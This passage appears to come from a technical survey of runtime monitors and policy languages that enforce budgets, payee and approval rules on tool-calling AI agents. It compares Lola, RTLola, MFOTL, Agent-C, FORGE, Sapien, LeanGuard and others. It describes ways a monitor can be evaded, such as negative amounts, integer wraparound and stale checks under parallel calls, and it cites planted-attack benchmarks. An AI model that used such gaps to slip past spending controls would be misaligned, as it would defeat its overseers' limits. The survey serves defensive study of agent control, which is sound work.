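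The proof makes no assumptions about the agent, so it holds even if an attacker controls every call, provided that all payments go through the monitor. It also covers traces of any length, which testing on recorded runs cannot do.

The claim limits actual spending to 100 only under the assumption that `amount` is never negative. Suppose the total is 80 and the agent proposes a payment of −50. The total falls to 30, so the agent can then pay another 70. If the payment tool ignores negative amounts, the agent has spent 150 while `total` never exceeded 100.

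Computer arithmetic can cause a similar failure. The proof treats numbers as mathematical integers, but an unsigned 32-bit number can wrap around to 0 after 4,294,967,295. A total of 80 plus a payment of 4,294,967,290 would then give 74, and the monitor would allow the payment. The condition `amount <= 100 - total[-1, 0]` avoids this because the previous total is at most 100, so the subtraction can't go below 0.

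### Assumptions and assertions in Lola

A tool can carry out such proofs automatically. Baumeister, Dauer and colleagues, in *Monitoring with Verified Guarantees*, extend Lola with two kinds of annotation:

```
assume <a1> amount >= 0
assert <a1> total <= 100 and total >= total[-1, 0]
```

The label `a1` links the assertion to its assumption. The second half of the assertion states that the total never falls, which rules out the negative-payment trick. An assertion is in effect a small temporal formula with an implicit "always", so this method combines the two styles by using equations to describe how the monitor works and a formula to state what must be true of it.

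The tool copies the equations for a few neighbouring positions and passes them to an SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying logical and arithmetic conditions. The solver looks for values that satisfy the assumptions and equations but violate the assertion. If there are none, the assertion holds.

The tool has to cover three cases. At the start of a trace, offsets can return defaults. In the middle they don't, and the solver may assume that the assertion holds at neighbouring positions, as in the induction proof. At the end, forward references can return defaults. For the budget, whose largest offset is −1, the start case covers traces of one and two events, and the middle case covers everything after that.

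The method never accepts a false assertion, but it can reject a true one. Baumeister and colleagues give this example:

```
assume <a1> a <= 10
sum := if sum[-1, 0] <= 10 then 0 else sum[-1, 0] + a
assert <a1> sum <= 100
```

The stream `sum` starts at 0 and stays there, so the assertion is true. But in the middle of a trace, the solver assumes only that the previous sum was at most 100. It can start from 95, add 10 and report a violation, although no real trace reaches 95. The stronger assertion `sum <= 10` prevents this, because the next sum after any value up to 10 is 0. The author has to find such an assertion, and since the general problem is undecidable, no tool can always find one.

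### Errors in specifications that had passed their tests

Baumeister and colleagues tried the method on ten aviation specifications, which had 133 output streams in total and were based on interviews with engineers at the German Aerospace Center. The people who wrote them had tested them with log files and simulations and considered them correct. After the team added assumptions and 50 assertions, the tool found errors in four specifications and an unintended result in another. The errors included wrong default values, a division by zero, a missing condition and wrong comparisons with thresholds. The solver processed every request within seconds.

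| Specification | What the author asserted | What the tool found |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel level | A low-fuel warning, once on, stays on | The equation computed the fuel used, not the fuel left |
| Frozen sensor | No alarm while the readings keep changing | A first reading of 0 matched the default for all earlier readings |
| Choice between two sensors | The two trust scores are never equal | At 50 percent each, both triggers fired |

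The same errors can easily occur in agent rules. Someone writing a warning at 80 percent of a budget could confuse money spent with money left, as happened with the fuel warning. Assertions are especially useful for catching wrong defaults, because these pass the checks for well-formedness and types.

The study doesn't show how the tool compares with a careful manual review. The team acknowledge such a review could have found the errors, though they consider it tedious and error-prone when rules depend on time. The results also depend on someone writing a useful assertion. An author who misunderstands a rule may put the same mistake into both the equation and the assertion, and the proof will still succeed. The team suggest having different people write the two.

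The proof also covers only the equations, so a compiler could still introduce errors when it turns them into a program. For that step, Baumeister and colleagues point to a separate toolkit that checks Lola monitors translated into the programming language Rust.

### When an assumption turns out to be false

A proof that relies on an assumption guarantees nothing about a trace that violates that assumption. Baumeister and colleagues therefore use a monitor that always checks the assumptions. To save work, it checks an assertion only while a violated assumption can still affect that assertion, since the proof guarantees the assertion the rest of the time.

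The test used logs of 10 million events to compare this approach with a monitor that checks everything at every event. The assumption limited each input value, and the assertion limited the sum of recent values.

| Events that violate an assumption | Change in running time |
|---|---|
| None | 8 to 64 percent less |
| Half | Between 16 percent less and 19 percent more |
| All | 19 to 34 percent more |

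The savings were largest when the assertion added up many values. Speed hardly matters for a single agent's payments, but the assumptions still need to be checked. In the experiment, a bad value stopped having an effect once it left the window of recent values. A running total keeps every past value, so a single negative amount would affect every later budget decision. The monitor should therefore reject such a call before adding its amount to the total.

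## What happens when a call must be stopped in advance, or an expected event never comes?

To stop a payment, a monitor has to evaluate the rule before the payment happens, using the history so far plus the proposed call. A missing receipt poses a different difficulty, because no event arrives for the monitor to evaluate. Both problems depend more on when the monitor runs and which events it counts as history than on whether the rule is an equation or a formula.

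### From reporting to blocking

The program that passes the agent's calls to its tools, often called a gateway, holds the payment call and reports it to the monitor as if it had already happened. The monitor computes its new state, which is a new total in a stream language or updated tables in MFOTL. If the new state breaks no rule, the gateway keeps it and runs the call. Otherwise, it refuses the call and restores the old state.

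If the gateway does not restore the old state, later decisions are wrong. The table shows the total on the example trace with only the budget rule in force.

| Minute | Payment | Violation only reported | Blocked, old state restored | Blocked, but still counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 30 | 40 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 55 | 30 | 110 | 80 | 110 |
| 70 | 10 | 120 | 90 | 120, so blocked too |

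In the last column, the monitor rejects the payment of 10 even though the agent has spent only 80. One mistaken proposal of 1,000 would block every later payment.

In Lola, the author can prevent this with the `allowed` stream from the budget proof, which adds an amount to the total only if the monitor permits the payment. An MFOTL author doesn't need to change the formula, because the enforcement tool edits the trace. *Scaling Up Proactive Enforcement*, by Hublet, Lima and colleagues, describes EnfGuard, a tool that removes blocked events from the history before it evaluates the next ones. The sum in the budget formula then covers only payments that took place, so the same formula works for reporting and blocking.

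A monitor that reads the agent's log needs more care. *Agentao* (2026) describes software for running agents that gives the model a result message even for a denied call, since some tool-calling interfaces require a result for every call. The log therefore contains a call and a result for a payment that never happened. In RTLola, a second input can record whether the call ran:

```
input amount: UInt32
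input executed: Bool
output total
  eval @(amount && executed) when executed
       with total.offset(by: -1).defaults(to: 0) + amount
```

The `when` condition makes RTLola skip the update for a denied call, so the next offset refers to the last total it computed. *Active Monitoring with RTLola* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and Scheerer, 2025) uses the same pattern to count only a drone's high-altitude readings. In MFOTL, the log can use separate event names, such as `proposed` and `pay`.

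### Which rules blocking can enforce

Hublet, Basin and Krstić, in *Real-time Policy Enforcement with Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*, sort events into those an enforcer can suppress, those it can cause, and those it can only observe. In their example, an enforcer can keep a door shut but cannot stop anyone from knocking, so it cannot enforce a rule against knocking. For the bill-paying agent, the gateway can suppress payments and cause alerts to the user, but it can only observe receipts, which come from outside.

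The budget, rate, payee and approval rules can fail only at a payment, so blocking payments is enough to enforce them. The receipt rule fails when a receipt that is due doesn't arrive. A gateway could enforce it by blocking every payment, since no receipt would then be due. *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (2024) rules out such solutions by requiring transparency, which means that the enforcer may intervene only when the policy would otherwise be violated.

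A more useful rule blocks further payments while a receipt is overdue:

```
always (pay → not ((not receipt) since[more than 10 minutes ago] pay))
```

If the agent proposed another payment at minute 95, the formula would be false, because the payment at minute 70 would be 25 minutes old and still have no receipt. The gateway could block the new payment. This rule needs no clock events, since the proposed payment triggers the check. But it can't undo the payment at minute 70, and it doesn't alert the user at minute 80.

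### Two payments checked against the same balance

Suppose the agent has spent 80 of its limit of 100 and sends two payments of 15 in parallel. The gateway checks the first, computes 80 + 15 = 95, and passes it on. If the gateway updates the total only when the payment tool confirms, it also checks the second payment against a total of 80, so both pass and the agent spends 110.

Adding each amount at the time of the check closes this gap, but a payment that later fails then stays in the total. The usual solution is a reservation. The gateway sets the amount aside before the call and corrects the figure afterwards. In Lola:

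```
allowed   := propose and committed[-1, 0] + amount <= 100
committed := committed[-1, 0] + (if allowed then amount else 0)
                              - (if settle then reserved - charged else 0)
```

The input `settle` is true when a call ends. `reserved` is the amount set aside for that call, and `charged` is what it cost, or 0 if it failed.

| Event | Decision | `committed` afterwards |
|---|---|---|
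| Before the two calls | – | 80 |
| First payment of 15 proposed | allowed | 95 |
| Second payment of 15 proposed | blocked, since 95 + 15 = 110 | 95 |
| First payment fails, charged 0 | – | 80 |
| Second payment proposed again | allowed | 95 |
| Second payment succeeds, charged 15 | – | 95 |

As long as no call costs more than its reservation, actual spending cannot exceed 100. In MFOTL with sums, the author can use "since" to drop failed calls:

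```
s = SUM of a over all (a, i) with (not failed(i)) since reserved(a, i)
```

Here i identifies the call, so two equal payments count separately. The sum covers every call that has a reservation and has not failed, whether or not it has finished. If a call can cost less than its reservation, the formula must also subtract the difference.

Neither specification helps if two copies of the monitor read the same old state at the same moment, so the check and the update must form one indivisible step. *Bounded Autonomy* (2026) describes a gateway for model and tool calls that makes each reservation this way and saves a record of it before sending the call, so a crash cannot erase the record.

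Some calls end without a clear result. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) points out that a response can time out after the action has taken effect. *Agent libOS* (2026), a runtime system for agents, releases a reservation only if the call definitely never started. If the outcome is unclear and no better measurement exists, it charges the full reserved amount. A gateway that released the money at every timeout could count only one payment when the agent had paid the same bill twice.

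Reservations tie up extra money when a call's cost is uncertain. The default estimator in Khan's budget library reserves four to six times what a model call actually costs. At 1,000 sessions a day and an average cost of $0.50 each, it reserves about $3,000 a day for $500 of spending. A more exact estimate brings the reservation close to the real cost but adds about one to two seconds per call. Payments to a payee avoid this problem because the amount is an argument of the call.

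### An experiment with shared budgets

The problem gets worse when several agents share a budget. Peng (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, gives the example of a team that has spent 9 of its 10 credits. Two agents each transfer one credit from different accounts, both transfers pass the budget check, and the team has then spent 11. A database that checks only for conflicting changes to accounts finds none, because the transfers conflict only through the budget. Peng calls this a stale authorization, in which the system acts on a permission after the facts behind it have changed.

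Peng's system, MasuGate, aims for policy-state serializability, which means that overlapping calls must produce the same result as running them one at a time in some order. In that order, each allowed call must pass the rules against the state just before it, and a denied call must change nothing. Lola and MFOTL both define their results on a single sequence of events, so a gateway needs this property before it can reliably check either kind of rule on concurrent calls.

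To achieve this, MasuGate works out which shared facts, such as one team's budget, each rule reads and each action changes. It either locks only those facts from the check until the action takes effect, or reserves part of the budget. In one test, 256 transfers competed for a budget with room for 50. A simple check followed by the payment let through 79.4 transfers on average. Cedar, a policy language for access control, let through 80.8 when the application supplied the current total with each request. Both versions of MasuGate let through exactly 50.

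A single lock on everything also allowed exactly 50, but it makes unrelated work wait. When each transfer took 10 milliseconds and the transfers drew on 16 separate budgets, MasuGate processed 86.4 transfers per second, compared with 52.7 for the single lock. The single lock was slightly faster when transfers were instantaneous.

Human approval makes the gap between check and payment much longer. In another test, one transfer waited a second for approval. During that second, 16 unrelated transfers and another from the same budget arrived.

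| Method | Approved transfer still valid? | Unrelated transfers completed during the wait |
|---|---|---|
| Lock everything | Yes | 0 of 16 |
| Check again after approval | No, the competitor had used the money | 16 of 16 |
| Lock only the affected budget | Yes | 16 of 16 |
| Reserve the amount | Yes | 16 of 16 |

Checking again prevents overspending, but the system then refuses a payment the user has just approved. Locks and reservations both avoid this. The competitor is refused at once under a reservation but waits about a second for its refusal under a lock. Neither method scaled well in the prototype. With 64 teams and many pending approvals, only 12.4 percent of the unrelated transfers finished within the one-second wait with reservations, and 7.5 percent with locks.

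The last test used a scripted purchasing process with three limits: a daily cost per agent, a budget per team, and the stock of each item. Peng compared MasuGate with two tools for governing agents, Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit and Omnigent.

| System | Purchases completed, of 256 | Purchases within all limits |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Governance Toolkit | 71.6 | 59.0 |
| Omnigent | 107.6 | 66.2 |
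| MasuGate, either version | 70.6 | 70.6 |

The figures are averages over five runs. Microsoft's toolkit never broke the daily cost limit, because its built-in cost guard checks and charges in one step. Its violations involved team budgets and stock, where the decision came before the database update. This supports the idea that the gap between check and update causes the overspending. Another integration could close that gap, so the results don't show that the two tools must fail.

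These tests used no language model and kept all the shared facts in one database. The guarantee holds only if every change to those facts goes through MasuGate. It doesn't yet cover outside services such as a bank, which can't join a database transaction. For these, Peng proposes a reservation before the call and a reconciliation afterwards, but leaves the design and testing to future work.

### The missing receipt at minute 80

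The receipt rule fails at minute 80 of the example trace, ten minutes after the payment to C. Suppose the agent's next event were a lookup at minute 95. The time of the first report would then depend on what makes the monitor run:

| Monitor | First report |
|---|---|
| Formula or equation evaluated only at events | Minute 95 |
| RTLola stream evaluated every 12 minutes | Minute 84 |
| MTL formula with a clock event every minute | Minute 81 |
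| RTLola stream that starts at the payment | Minute 80 |
| TeSSLa's `delay` | Minute 80 |

Without the lookup, the first monitor would never report the failure.

Convent and colleagues write a similar timeout rule both ways in TeSSLa. The first version subtracts the times of two events and reports a violation when the late event arrives. The second uses `delay` and reports the violation at the deadline. An operator may want both, because the first can measure how late the event was.

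In RTLola, the rule can follow a pattern that Baumeister and colleagues call a deadline watchdog, in which a stream starts at an event and runs its check a fixed time later. If every payment has an identifier and its receipt repeats it, the watchdog needs one parameterized stream:

```
input paid_id: UInt64
input receipt_id: UInt64
output overdue(id)
  spawn with paid_id
  eval @10min with true
  close when id = receipt_id
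```

Each payment creates an instance with its own ten-minute timer, and the matching receipt deletes it. On the example trace, the receipts at minutes 5, 33 and 58 delete the first three instances. The fourth remains and becomes true at minute 80, then again every ten minutes until a receipt arrives. These repeats work as a reminder. Because the timers are separate, a second payment at minute 75 would not affect the minute-80 deadline, though it would in the one-line TeSSLa version.

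An MFOTL or MTL monitor can gain the same ability from clock events. A small program outside the agent adds an event called `tick` to the trace every minute, and the monitor evaluates the MTL receipt formula at each tick. The formula is violated when a payment is more than ten minutes old and no receipt has followed it. It still holds at the tick in minute 80, when the payment is exactly ten minutes old, and fails at the tick in minute 81. With a tick every second, the delay would shrink to one second, but the monitor would process 60 times as many ticks.

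Ticks can also change the meaning of other rules. The operator "previously" refers to the previous event, which may now be a tick. A rule that requires an approval immediately before each payment would fail whenever a tick came between them. Lola's offsets have the same problem.

EnfGuard avoids it by keeping the clock separate from the trace. It reads the time at every clock step but adds an entry to the trace only if it has to act. It also keeps a list of obligations with their deadlines, so the author can write the rule with a future operator:

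```
always, for all p and a:
  pay(p, a) → eventually[within 10 minutes] (receipt or alert(p))
```

The tool can't produce a receipt, but it can cause an alert. If neither has occurred by minute 80, it fulfils the obligation by sending `alert(C)`. In Hublet and colleagues' tests on six sets of policies and logs, EnfGuard could keep up with 1,000 to 10,000 events per second.

### Two systems that combine the styles

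Two studies from 2026 run one engine of each style. In both studies, the engines monitor simulated networks of small connected devices, some of which carry out attacks.

*Hybrid Hierarchical Runtime Verification for Edge-IoT Security* (Kekatos, Chintri and colleagues, 2026) combines MonPoly with RTLola. Simple Python programs first classify the events and count them over short periods. MonPoly then checks the resulting alerts for patterns, such as oversized messages from at least three different devices within 30 seconds. RTLola checks one rule, which raises an alarm if a device sends oversized messages and then no normal message for five seconds.

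MFOTL can also express the silence rule. But MonPoly's clock moves only when an event arrives, so if the whole network goes quiet, the alarm may be delayed indefinitely. The team acknowledge that ticks would solve this, but prefer a timer that is part of the specification. They use MonPoly for the other rules because they find combining data from several devices more awkward in RTLola.

In a ten-minute run with 15 devices, ten of them attackers, the system reported 137 incidents and listed only attacking devices in them. MonPoly found 107 and RTLola found 30, each between 4.99 and 5.01 seconds after the alert that started the timer. The Python programs averaged 57 microseconds per event on the devices and 711 microseconds at the next level.

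The 30 alarms show that RTLola meets its deadlines, but they don't show that MonPoly would have missed them. Network traffic never stopped during the run, and the two engines' part of the system received about eleven events per second. These events would have kept MonPoly's clock moving, so MonPoly would probably have reported each silence soon after the deadline.

*Hierarchical Security Monitoring for Edge-IoT* (Kekatos, Chintri and colleagues, 2026) places TeSSLa on each device and MonPoly at a shared gateway. TeSSLa checks the size, timing and validity of every message and sends one summary verdict every five seconds. MonPoly looks for three devices with repeated suspicious verdicts within a minute. The work is split this way because checking each message on the device takes few resources, whereas sending every message to a central MonPoly would take too much bandwidth and computing power.

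| | TeSSLa's checks alone | With MonPoly |
|---|---|---|
| Five-second periods with a coordinated attack, flagged | 12 of 16 | 14 of 16 |
| Periods from harmless devices, flagged | 8 of 34 | 8 of 34 |

TeSSLa's checks took 0.52 microseconds per message and MonPoly's about one microsecond per verdict. The gain from MonPoly is only two periods, and the team chose its threshold on the same recording. With a lower threshold, all 18 of MonPoly's alerts about coordinated attacks included at least one harmless device. All eight false alarms occurred because the log recorded whole seconds, so two messages in the same second seemed to arrive at once and broke the rate limit. On a second recording without this problem, the system flagged 1 of 23 harmless periods.

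### What carries over to tool-calling agents

The case for a clock-driven engine is stronger for an agent than for these networks. Among 15 devices, at least one is nearly always sending events, which keep MonPoly's clock moving. A single agent sends nothing once it has finished its task, as happens after minute 70.

The performance argument for splitting the monitoring mostly doesn't apply to an agent. Its tool calls are far less frequent than network messages, so microseconds per event hardly matter, and all its calls can go through one gateway. For the five example rules, using either MonPoly with ticks or RTLola alone would be simpler than running both. A split becomes more attractive when many agents share a budget. Local rules could then be checked beside each agent and the shared total in one place.

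The detection rates don't carry over to AI agents either, because they depend on simulated network attacks and thresholds chosen for those attacks. Neither study tested blocking. The TeSSLa study describes a component that would block definite violations and ask for confirmation of suspected ones, but the evaluation used only recorded logs.

Blocking would also require more reliable logging. In the RTLola study, about 1 percent of events disappeared between the shared log and the first monitor. That may be tolerable when an attacker sends hundreds of messages, but a budget monitor that missed one payment would allow too much spending from then on. If it missed an approval, it would block a payment that the user had authorized.

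## Which style do policy languages for agents use?

Of seven recent policy languages for tool-calling agents, four use temporal formulas, one uses database rules, one uses regular expressions, and one uses simple rules with a trigger and a condition. None is a stream language. Most can carry an argument from one call to another, but few can add up amounts, so enforcing a budget usually requires ordinary code outside the rule.

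### How a rule remembers an argument

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, present Agent-C, which builds rules from statements about pairs of calls. This one allows an agent to read a file only after opening the same file:

```
Before(read(file = f1), True, open(file = f2), f1 == f2)
```

The second part can limit the rule to certain reads, and `True` applies it to all of them. The last part links the two calls. It can also refer to an earlier result, so the payee rule would look like this:

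```
Before(pay(payee = p), True, r:lookup(name = .*), contains(output(r), p))
```

Agent-C translates each rule into first-order logic, where `Before` means that every payment has an earlier lookup with the required result, as `once returned(p)` does in MFOTL. An SMT solver then checks whether the trace, with the proposed call added, can still continue in a way that obeys every rule. If one rule required a log entry after each payment and another forbade log entries, Agent-C would block the payment because no continuation could satisfy both. A monitor that evaluates only the past would allow the payment.

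Statements about pairs of calls are harder to combine into a statement about three. Kamath and colleagues suggest using three `Seq` statements, one for each pair. But if the required order is "lookup, approve, pay", the trace "approve, lookup, pay, approve" satisfies all three statements even though no approval comes between the lookup and the payment.

*VIGIL* offers six ready-made temporal forms, including precedence, and links two calls by using the same variable in both. In its main example, slightly simplified here, an agent in a driving system must validate a motion estimate before using it:

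```
prec(action in {warpAffine} and transform = x,
     action in {validate_output} and target = x)
```

The variable can stand only for arguments, and conditions on a tool's output only check that output against a fixed text pattern. A rule can still match an approval to a payment, since both name the payee as an argument. In the payee rule, however, the payee first appears in a lookup result, so the program that records the trace would have to store each returned payee as an argument of some event.

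Arguments matter in practice. Without the step that extracts them from commands and scripts, the share of violations VIGIL found fell from 95.8 to 63.9 percent.

FORGE, which Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) describe in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, uses Datalog, a database language with recursive rules. The payee rule takes two lines:

```
Known(p) :- LookupResult(e, p).
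Deny(a)  :- Payment(a, p), not Known(p).
```

The first line means that p is known if some event e is a lookup result containing p. The second line blocks a payment to an unknown payee. The variable p has the same role as in MFOTL.

FORGE also records which events may have influenced which others, in a graph. Its main example blocks an email to an outsider if the email depends on both untrusted text and secret data. Two recursive lines trace the untrusted text:

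```
Tainted(v) :- UntrustedInput(v).
Tainted(v) :- DependsOn(v, u), Tainted(u).
```

As with the recursive rule about suspect documents, the chain of influence can be any length.

Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, use regular expressions over tool calls. A dot means "then", a plus sign means "or", and a star means "any number of times". A call can also store its arguments and result in a variable for later checks:

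```
lookup@r . pay(payee = PREDICATE(returned))*
```

This policy allows one lookup and then any number of payments. `returned` is a Python function that checks whether the payee is in the stored result r. Each Sapien policy applies to a single task. A language model writes it from the user's request and the tool documentation before the agent reads any outside content, so a planted email cannot change the policy.

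Regular expressions can also count in cycles, which past-time LTL cannot do. The policy `((pay + review) . (pay + review) . review)*` requires every third call to be a review and allows reviews elsewhere. It has the same form as the rule about reviewing every tenth call.

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, use the past-time operators "previous", "once" and "since", each with an optional time window. Their system, LeanGuard, can restrict an operator to events that concern the same user, conversation or resource. In a simplified version of its notation, a rule that requires a recent approval for the same payee would be:

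```
within payee (ONCE[10 min] approved)
```

The restriction plays the same role as a parameterized stream, but LeanGuard filters the history down to one payee instead of creating instances.

LeanGuard also handles single-use confirmations. Each confirmation applies to one exact call, including its arguments, and to the current state of the data. The runtime records the call before the tool runs, so the agent cannot reuse the confirmation while the outcome is unknown.

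Sankar and colleagues proved that the program that evaluates these operators always agrees with their logical definition. They used Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. In the proof, they read the history from newest to oldest, which turns "once" into "eventually" and "since" into "until", so they could use an existing Lean library for LTL.

In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) add quantifiers to LTL that range over values collected from the trace. One of their rules requires the agent to process every number that an earlier tool produced:

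```
forall x in D_numbers. CalledWith(tool_b, {i: x})
```

This rule keeps values but not when they occurred. In the paper's formal definition, built-in statements such as `CalledWith` apply to the whole trace, whatever temporal operators surround them. The paper's formula `G(search → F cite)` is supposed to mean that a citation follows every search, but under this definition a trace that cites first and searches afterwards also satisfies it.

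Other statements therefore have to express order. `Before(approve, pay)` compares only the first approval with the first payment, so it holds on the example trace. `InstanceBefore(approve, 1, pay, 1)` numbers calls from 0, so it compares the second approval with the second payment. It catches the payment at minute 30 because the second approval comes later, at minute 54. Neither statement checks payees or amounts. For the payee rule, an author could write a custom function, which receives the trace and the current position.

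AgentSpec, by Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2026), has the simplest structure. Each rule names a triggering event, a condition and an action, such as blocking the call. The VIGIL paper notes that AgentSpec evaluates a rule when the agent proposes the triggering action, so the decision can't draw on evidence elsewhere in the trace. The code behind the condition would have to keep any record of an earlier lookup.

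### Where the running total comes from

| System | How it could enforce a budget |
|---|---|
| Agent-C | Ask the payment tool for the total so far |
| AgentLTL | Call a custom function |
| VIGIL | No sums |
| LeanGuard | Call a Lean function that reads the history |
| FORGE | Add up recorded payments in Datalog |
| Sapien | Add up stored amounts, for a fixed number of payments |
| AgentSpec | Rely on the code behind the condition |

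Agent-C's rules can add two numbers, but none of its predicates sums a value over the trace. The rules can also query a tool's data through functions that the tool's developer provides. Kamath and colleagues use one such function to check that a refund goes to the original payment method. A budget rule could get the total spent from the payment tool in the same way and add the proposed amount. That total would include payments that the user made without the agent, which a total computed from the agent's trace would miss. But Kamath and colleagues assume that nothing else changes the data in the meantime, and parallel payments from a shared budget break that assumption.

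Limits on the number of calls are easier. AgentLTL has a built-in counter, and `CalledN(pay, 2, ≤)` allows at most two payments in the whole run. VIGIL can express the same limit by nesting:

```
always not (pay and earlier (pay and earlier pay))
```

Both rules would flag the third payment in the example trace, at minute 55. A limit of ten payments would need eleven nested conditions in VIGIL, but in AgentLTL only the number would change. Neither rule is a rate limit, because old payments never drop out of the count. Elkoussy and Perez say their standard set of constraints doesn't cover timing or resource use, among other things.

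In Sapien, a policy can store the first payment and check that the second fits within the remaining budget. The star operator repeats a pattern but cannot add up a value across repetitions, so a policy for ten payments would need ten variables.

FORGE comes closest to a budget written entirely as a rule, because Soufflé, the Datalog engine it uses, supports sums:

```
Deny(a) :- Payment(a, x), s = sum y : { Executed(e, y) }, s + x > 100.
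```

Each executed payment is a separate event e, so two payments of 40 count separately. For a rate limit, the policy author would also have to record a timestamp with every payment and subtract it from the current time. An MTL time bound or an RTLola window handles this automatically.

LeanGuard does arithmetic in predicates, which are ordinary Lean functions that can inspect the whole history. The proof about its temporal operators holds for any predicates, so it doesn't show that a budget predicate adds up the right amounts. A policy writer can prove that separately, and the proof applies to the same code that runs.

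Sankar and colleagues also use Lean to repair blocked calls. If an agent has spent 60 of a budget of 100 and tries to spend 70 more, Lean can find and prove that 40 is allowed, provided the task permits a smaller amount. In a replay of blocked calls, Lean found a permitted alternative for 88 of the 252 that had failed because of an argument's value, in a median time of two milliseconds. The agents never received these repairs, so the experiment doesn't show whether the repairs would have helped.

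Policy writers can easily leave out running totals. When Sankar and colleagues wrote policies for a telecom benchmark, they did not formalize its limit on the total extra data a customer can receive. An LLM judge later flagged runs that had broken rules of this kind, although LeanGuard had approved every call.

### What the evaluations measured

Most of these systems were tested with simulated customers or planted attacks. τ-bench and its successor τ²-bench give an agent customer-service tasks and a written policy. DTap, AgentDojo and Toolathlon provided the attack scenarios.

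| System | Test | Violations or attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-C | τ-bench, 115 retail tasks, Qwen3-32B | Runs that broke a rule: from 62% to 0% | From 26% to 53%, counting only runs within the rules |
| AgentLTL | 12 types of synthetic task, seven models | Compliance improved for five models and fell for two | Accuracy rose by 1.9 percentage points on average |
| VIGIL | 152 recorded runs | Found 69 of 72 violations; 8 false alarms in 80 harmless runs | Not measured, since no agent was running |
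| LeanGuard | τ²-bench, 278 tasks, five models | Forbidden calls that took effect: from at least 33 to 0 | From 72.7% to 70.9% |
| LeanGuard | DTap, seven areas of work | Successful direct attacks: from 57.9% to 5.9% | From 53.1% to 12.5% |
| FORGE | AgentDojo | About as many successful attacks as with information-flow control | Substantially more than with information-flow control |
| Sapien | AgentDojo | Policies ruled out 93–95% of attacks | Within a few percent of an unrestricted agent |
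| Sapien | Toolathlon | Policies ruled out 62–85% of attacks | Within a few percent of an unrestricted agent |

These figures can't be used to rank the systems, because the tests and measures differ. Agent-C and LeanGuard reach zero violations because they execute only calls that satisfy their rules, so this result is little evidence of whether the rules capture the written policy. The effect on completed tasks is more informative. Agent-C roughly doubled them for Qwen3-32B, partly because the unrestricted agent often finished a task but broke a rule along the way. Claude Sonnet 4.5 already followed the retail rules in 93 percent of runs without help, and its completion rate rose only from 76.5 to 80.5 percent. In 17 adversarial retail tasks, the same model carried out the harmful request 29 percent of the time without Agent-C and never with it.

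Counts of blocked calls can exaggerate a monitor's benefit. LeanGuard stopped 1,702 calls on τ²-bench in two sets of runs. In the one set of runs without LeanGuard, only 33 of the calls that broke its rules are known to have taken effect. Many of the others would have failed anyway, for example because the agent called a tool that only the customer could use. The count of 33 is a minimum because the replay could not check whether customers had consented.

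Agents completed far fewer tasks on DTap because the researchers gave them permission to read data but not to change it, so bookings and trades failed along with most of the attacks. In telecom, where ordinary tasks rarely required changes, agents completed 75 percent of tasks with or without LeanGuard, and the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1 to 2.4 percent.

Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker fully controls the agent, and checked whether the policy permits any sequence of calls that carries out the attack. This test is stricter than measuring how often attacks succeed. Like the checks that an author can run on rules in advance, it searches for a trace that meets given conditions. On Toolathlon's long tasks, Sapien's policies ruled out about twice as many attacks as a simple list of permitted tools did.

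AgentLTL's main setting blocks a call that breaks a rule but allows it if the agent immediately repeats it unchanged, so it is closer to a warning than to enforcement. Gemma-4-31B's average compliance score rose from 0.79 to 0.96 under this setting. A stricter setting ends the run after repeated violations. Three of the seven models scored lowest under it of the three settings, because a model can't recover once its run has ended.

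VIGIL uses a language model to translate written rules into its notation, and some of its false alarms came from that step. One rule restricted bulk changes to a calendar, but the translation left out "bulk", so VIGIL flagged a single rescheduled appointment. VIGIL was also run on 216 executions of published agent skills, and its developers confirmed 34 of its 44 alerts. In one case, reported to NVIDIA, an agent kept resubmitting failed jobs to expensive graphics processors because nothing limited the number of retries.

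Two of these studies compare their own systems with AgentSpec. On Agent-C's retail test with Qwen3-32B, AgentSpec kept 84 percent of runs within the rules, and agents completed 37 percent of tasks. On the airline test, agents completed 38.7 percent of tasks with AgentSpec and 35.8 percent with Agent-C, but with AgentSpec they broke a rule in about a fifth of runs. On VIGIL's 152 recorded runs, AgentSpec found 34 of the 72 violations. It nearly matched VIGIL on AgentDojo's recorded runs, finding 290 violations to VIGIL's 298, because those violations can usually be detected from a single call. Developers of competing systems ran both comparisons, so part of the gap may come from how they wrote AgentSpec's rules.

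The published times are per task or per run, not per call. With Qwen3-32B, an ordinary τ-bench task took 333 seconds without restrictions, 409 seconds with AgentSpec and 480 seconds with Agent-C. VIGIL took 4.4 seconds per run, including 4.05 seconds for the language model's translation and 0.27 seconds for the check. A deployment could store and reuse the translated rules.

### Stream languages and agents so far

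As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a monitor for agent tool calls in Lola, RTLola or TeSSLa. The closest published work is probably two monitors by Kekatos and colleagues that combine RTLola or TeSSLa with MonPoly, but these are for networks of small devices.

One likely reason is that the usual benchmarks contain few numeric rules. Most of the rules that LeanGuard enforces on τ²-bench concern identity, ownership, consent or the order of steps, which formulas can express well. Recorded agent runs also often lack the timestamps needed to check a rate limit.

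Several agent systems update stored values much as a stream equation does. ContrAgent's counters for calls and tokens and MasuGate's shared budget both work this way. Sapien tracks every position in the policy that the agent may have reached, along with the stored variables, and computes the next set from the previous set and the new call.

A stream language would move ContrAgent's counters from program code into the specification. An author could define a new quantity, such as spending per payee, without changing the program, and a reviewer could read its definition next to the limit. RTLola's checks of defaults and memory would then cover the counters too. MasuGate would gain less because it would still need its locks or reservations for simultaneous transfers.

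Sapien's policies could also be written as stream equations, since Boolean Lola can represent any finite automaton. A single specification could then cover both a running total and the permitted order of calls. But Sapien's regular expressions are much shorter than the equivalent equations, which matters because a language model has to write a new policy for every task.

FORGE would lose the most from a direct translation. In Lola, the shortest version of its rule about untrusted text is:

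```
tainted := untrusted or tainted[-1, false]
```

After one agent reads an untrusted document, this stream stays true for every later event, including actions by agents that never saw the document. FORGE marks only events that may depend on the document. A Lola specification could make the same distinction with a set of tainted events, but its author would have to implement the graph search that Datalog already provides.

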